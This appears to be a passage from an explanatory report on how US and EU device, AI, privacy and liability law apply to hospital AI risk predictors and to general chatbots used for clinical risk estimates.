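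The duty requires developers only to disclose information, so they can comply without testing the tool at the hospital that buys it. It also does not cover a chat model that a hospital obtains elsewhere and connects to its records itself.

ASTP/ONC's proposed HTI-5 rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would remove the model-card requirements entirely. They remain in the regulations unless that proposal becomes final. The office's reasons include a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. But Mondaq's *HHS Proposes Rule to Deregulate Health IT and Advance AI Interoperability* says the requirements were among the only federal transparency rules for AI in health care.

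A hospital's evaluation team could use a model card to check whether the developers tested the model on patients like the hospital's own, even if few clinicians read it. Hospitals had no such disclosures when they adopted the first version of Epic's sepsis model in 2018.

### Device law and the AI Act in Europe

The Medical Device Regulation classifies devices by risk. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. From class IIa upwards, an independent organisation called a notified body has to assess the product before it goes on sale. The manufacturer also has to evaluate it clinically and keep collecting evidence afterwards. A risk predictor sold for use on hospital wards would normally have to meet all these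 requirements.

The EU's AI Act adds duties. A medical device that is or contains an AI system can be "high-risk" under the Act if it needs assessment by a notified body. Its provider must then manage risks, check the quality of the training and test data, keep technical documentation, and design the system for human oversight and adequate accuracy. Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that, for regulated products, a system can also be high-risk because of a realistic way it could fail, whatever its stated purpose.

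These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed them:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Already in force | The Medical Device Regulation |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission to specify which AI Act duties it will limit because product law already gives equal protection |
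| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for uses the AI Act lists separately, including emergency patient triage |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

A predictor already on the market when the new duties start to apply to it is exempt from them unless its design changes significantly. Products built on language models may not keep this exemption for long, because replacing the underlying model could well count as a significant change.

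The rules could change again because the European Commission (2025) has proposed simplifying the device rules and changing how the AI Act's list of product laws treats medical devices.

The AI Act places separate duties on makers of general-purpose models. They must document their models and give companies that build on them enough information to understand the models' abilities and limits. Makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. Only the Commission supervises these duties. None of them requires OpenAI or Google to check whether a model's prediction of an 8% risk of death is accurate at a hospital in Lyon. Whoever turns the model into a clinical product has to check that.

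### One hospital, two ways to ask

Suppose a hospital connects a general model to its record system. Every hour, the model reads each patient's vital signs and notes and alerts a nurse if the predicted risk of deterioration in the next 12 hours reaches 8%.

In the US, this system closely matches the FDA's deterioration example. Hourly readings count as a pattern, so the system fails the first condition, and its alert prompts a decision too urgent for independent review. A vendor that sells the system has to satisfy the FDA that it is safe and effective for this use. The model's maker has to do so only if it also markets the model for predicting deterioration.

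The requirements are less clear if the hospital builds the system for its own patients. The FDA's guidance classifies software by function and includes no example of a hospital as developer. The hospital can ask the agency for a formal opinion on whether its system is a device, and it would be unwise to assume that building the system in-house removes the need for evidence.

In the EU, a vendor that sold the system would be its manufacturer and would need a notified body's approval. A hospital that built its own could be exempt from that step if the device were made and used only within that health institution. The hospital would still have to meet the general safety and performance requirements, document how it did so, and justify why no equivalent product on the market would serve its patients as well. That justification could be difficult if an approved deterioration model is already on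 sale. Under the AI Act, an organisation that gives a general-purpose system a new, high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties.

Now suppose that the hospital has installed nothing, and a doctor pastes the same record into an ordinary chat window and asks for the same 12-hour risk:

| | Alert built into the record system | Doctor's question in a chat window |
|---|---|---|
| US | The vendor must validate it; unclear if the hospital built it | Nobody has a device-law duty to validate it |
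| EU | The vendor must validate it, or the hospital if it built the system | Normally nobody, unless the chatbot's maker promotes it for this use |
| Maker of the general model | No duty to test this use unless it markets the model for it | The same |

MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots currently fall outside the FDA's remit. The EU requires organisations that use AI systems to support AI literacy among the staff who operate them, but this training does not validate the model. Validation could become a legal requirement if a hospital told every doctor to use a chatbot with a standard prompt, because the hospital would then be giving the model a clinical purpose, much as it would by installing an alert.

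Predictions made through a chat window are therefore less regulated, but they are also harder to test, partly because the hospital may have no record of them to compare with outcomes.

### Privacy and liability

Privacy law may restrict a doctor's use of a general-purpose model before device law does. Under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, a hospital generally needs a contract with any outside company that processes identifiable records for it, binding the company to protect them. A doctor's personal chat account normally has no such contract. The doctor could remove identifying details first, but HIPAA's standard method requires removing 18 kinds, including exact dates, and a free-text note can still identify someone in other ways. If the prediction depends on the timing of events, the doctor could write "day 2" instead of a date.

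EU law gives health data special protection. A hospital needs a legal ground for processing the data, a contract with any outside company that handles it, and safeguards if the data leaves the EU. The July 2026 regulation keeps these rules but allows organisations to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias in AI systems if this is strictly necessary and they protect the data. This could help a hospital check calibration by ethnic group. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers avoids sending records to an outside company, but it still has to control who can see them.

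Liability is less settled. In a US malpractice case, a court would generally ask whether the clinician acted as a reasonably careful colleague would have. A doctor who sent a patient home because of a chatbot's untested risk estimate would have difficulty meeting that standard, even if no device rule required testing. So might a doctor who ignored a well-validated alert. The hospital can be liable for its employees' negligence and for carelessness in choosing or maintaining a system. In the EU, a new product liability directive explicitly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets an injured patient claim compensation for a defective product without proving that the maker was negligent.

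### Lighter or stricter rules

The FDA is considering how to regulate devices that contain generative AI. Its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that it is not guidance and proposes no change in policy. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that the approach under discussion would rank devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. Makers would test them on benchmarks and then confirm the results clinically, for example with a silent run, which the FDA calls shadow deployment. The agency also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

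The paper drew hundreds of comments, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). The case for lighter rules is that delay also harms patients. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a poorly designed framework could keep useful tools from patients and discourage investment. Its members include device manufacturers and makers of general models, which have an interest in the outcome, but the concern may still be valid. Others object on legal grounds. Critics of the 2022 guidance argued that the FDA had imposed conditions that Congress never wrote, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

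People who want stricter rules point to the products that escape review. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at NYU, told MedTech Dive that she considers commercial chatbots one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI for health. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a non-profit, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. Such oversight is hard to limit, because a rule that covered every product able to answer a medical question would also cover search engines. A narrower rule could apply when a chatbot gives a numerical risk for an identifiable patient, because someone might then act on an untested figure.

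Risk scores also show a weakness in the FDA's proposed ranking. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) gives a health risk score as an example of a purely informational output, the least independent kind. But a score can change what doctors do even if it recommends nothing. For example, a low score can mean that nobody reviews the patient's chart. The harm from a wrong score should therefore matter more than the fact that the software takes no action.

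People also disagree about who should do the testing. Groups representing hospitals and doctors want the FDA to hold developers responsible because developers are best equipped to evaluate their products (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). They are partly right, because only the developer can disclose what data a model was trained on or promise to keep a version unchanged. The FDA has suggested that makers of general models could file such information confidentially with the agency. But only the hospital has its own patients' outcomes, so it has to supply them or do the local calibration check itself. A law that placed every duty on the developer could leave that check undone.
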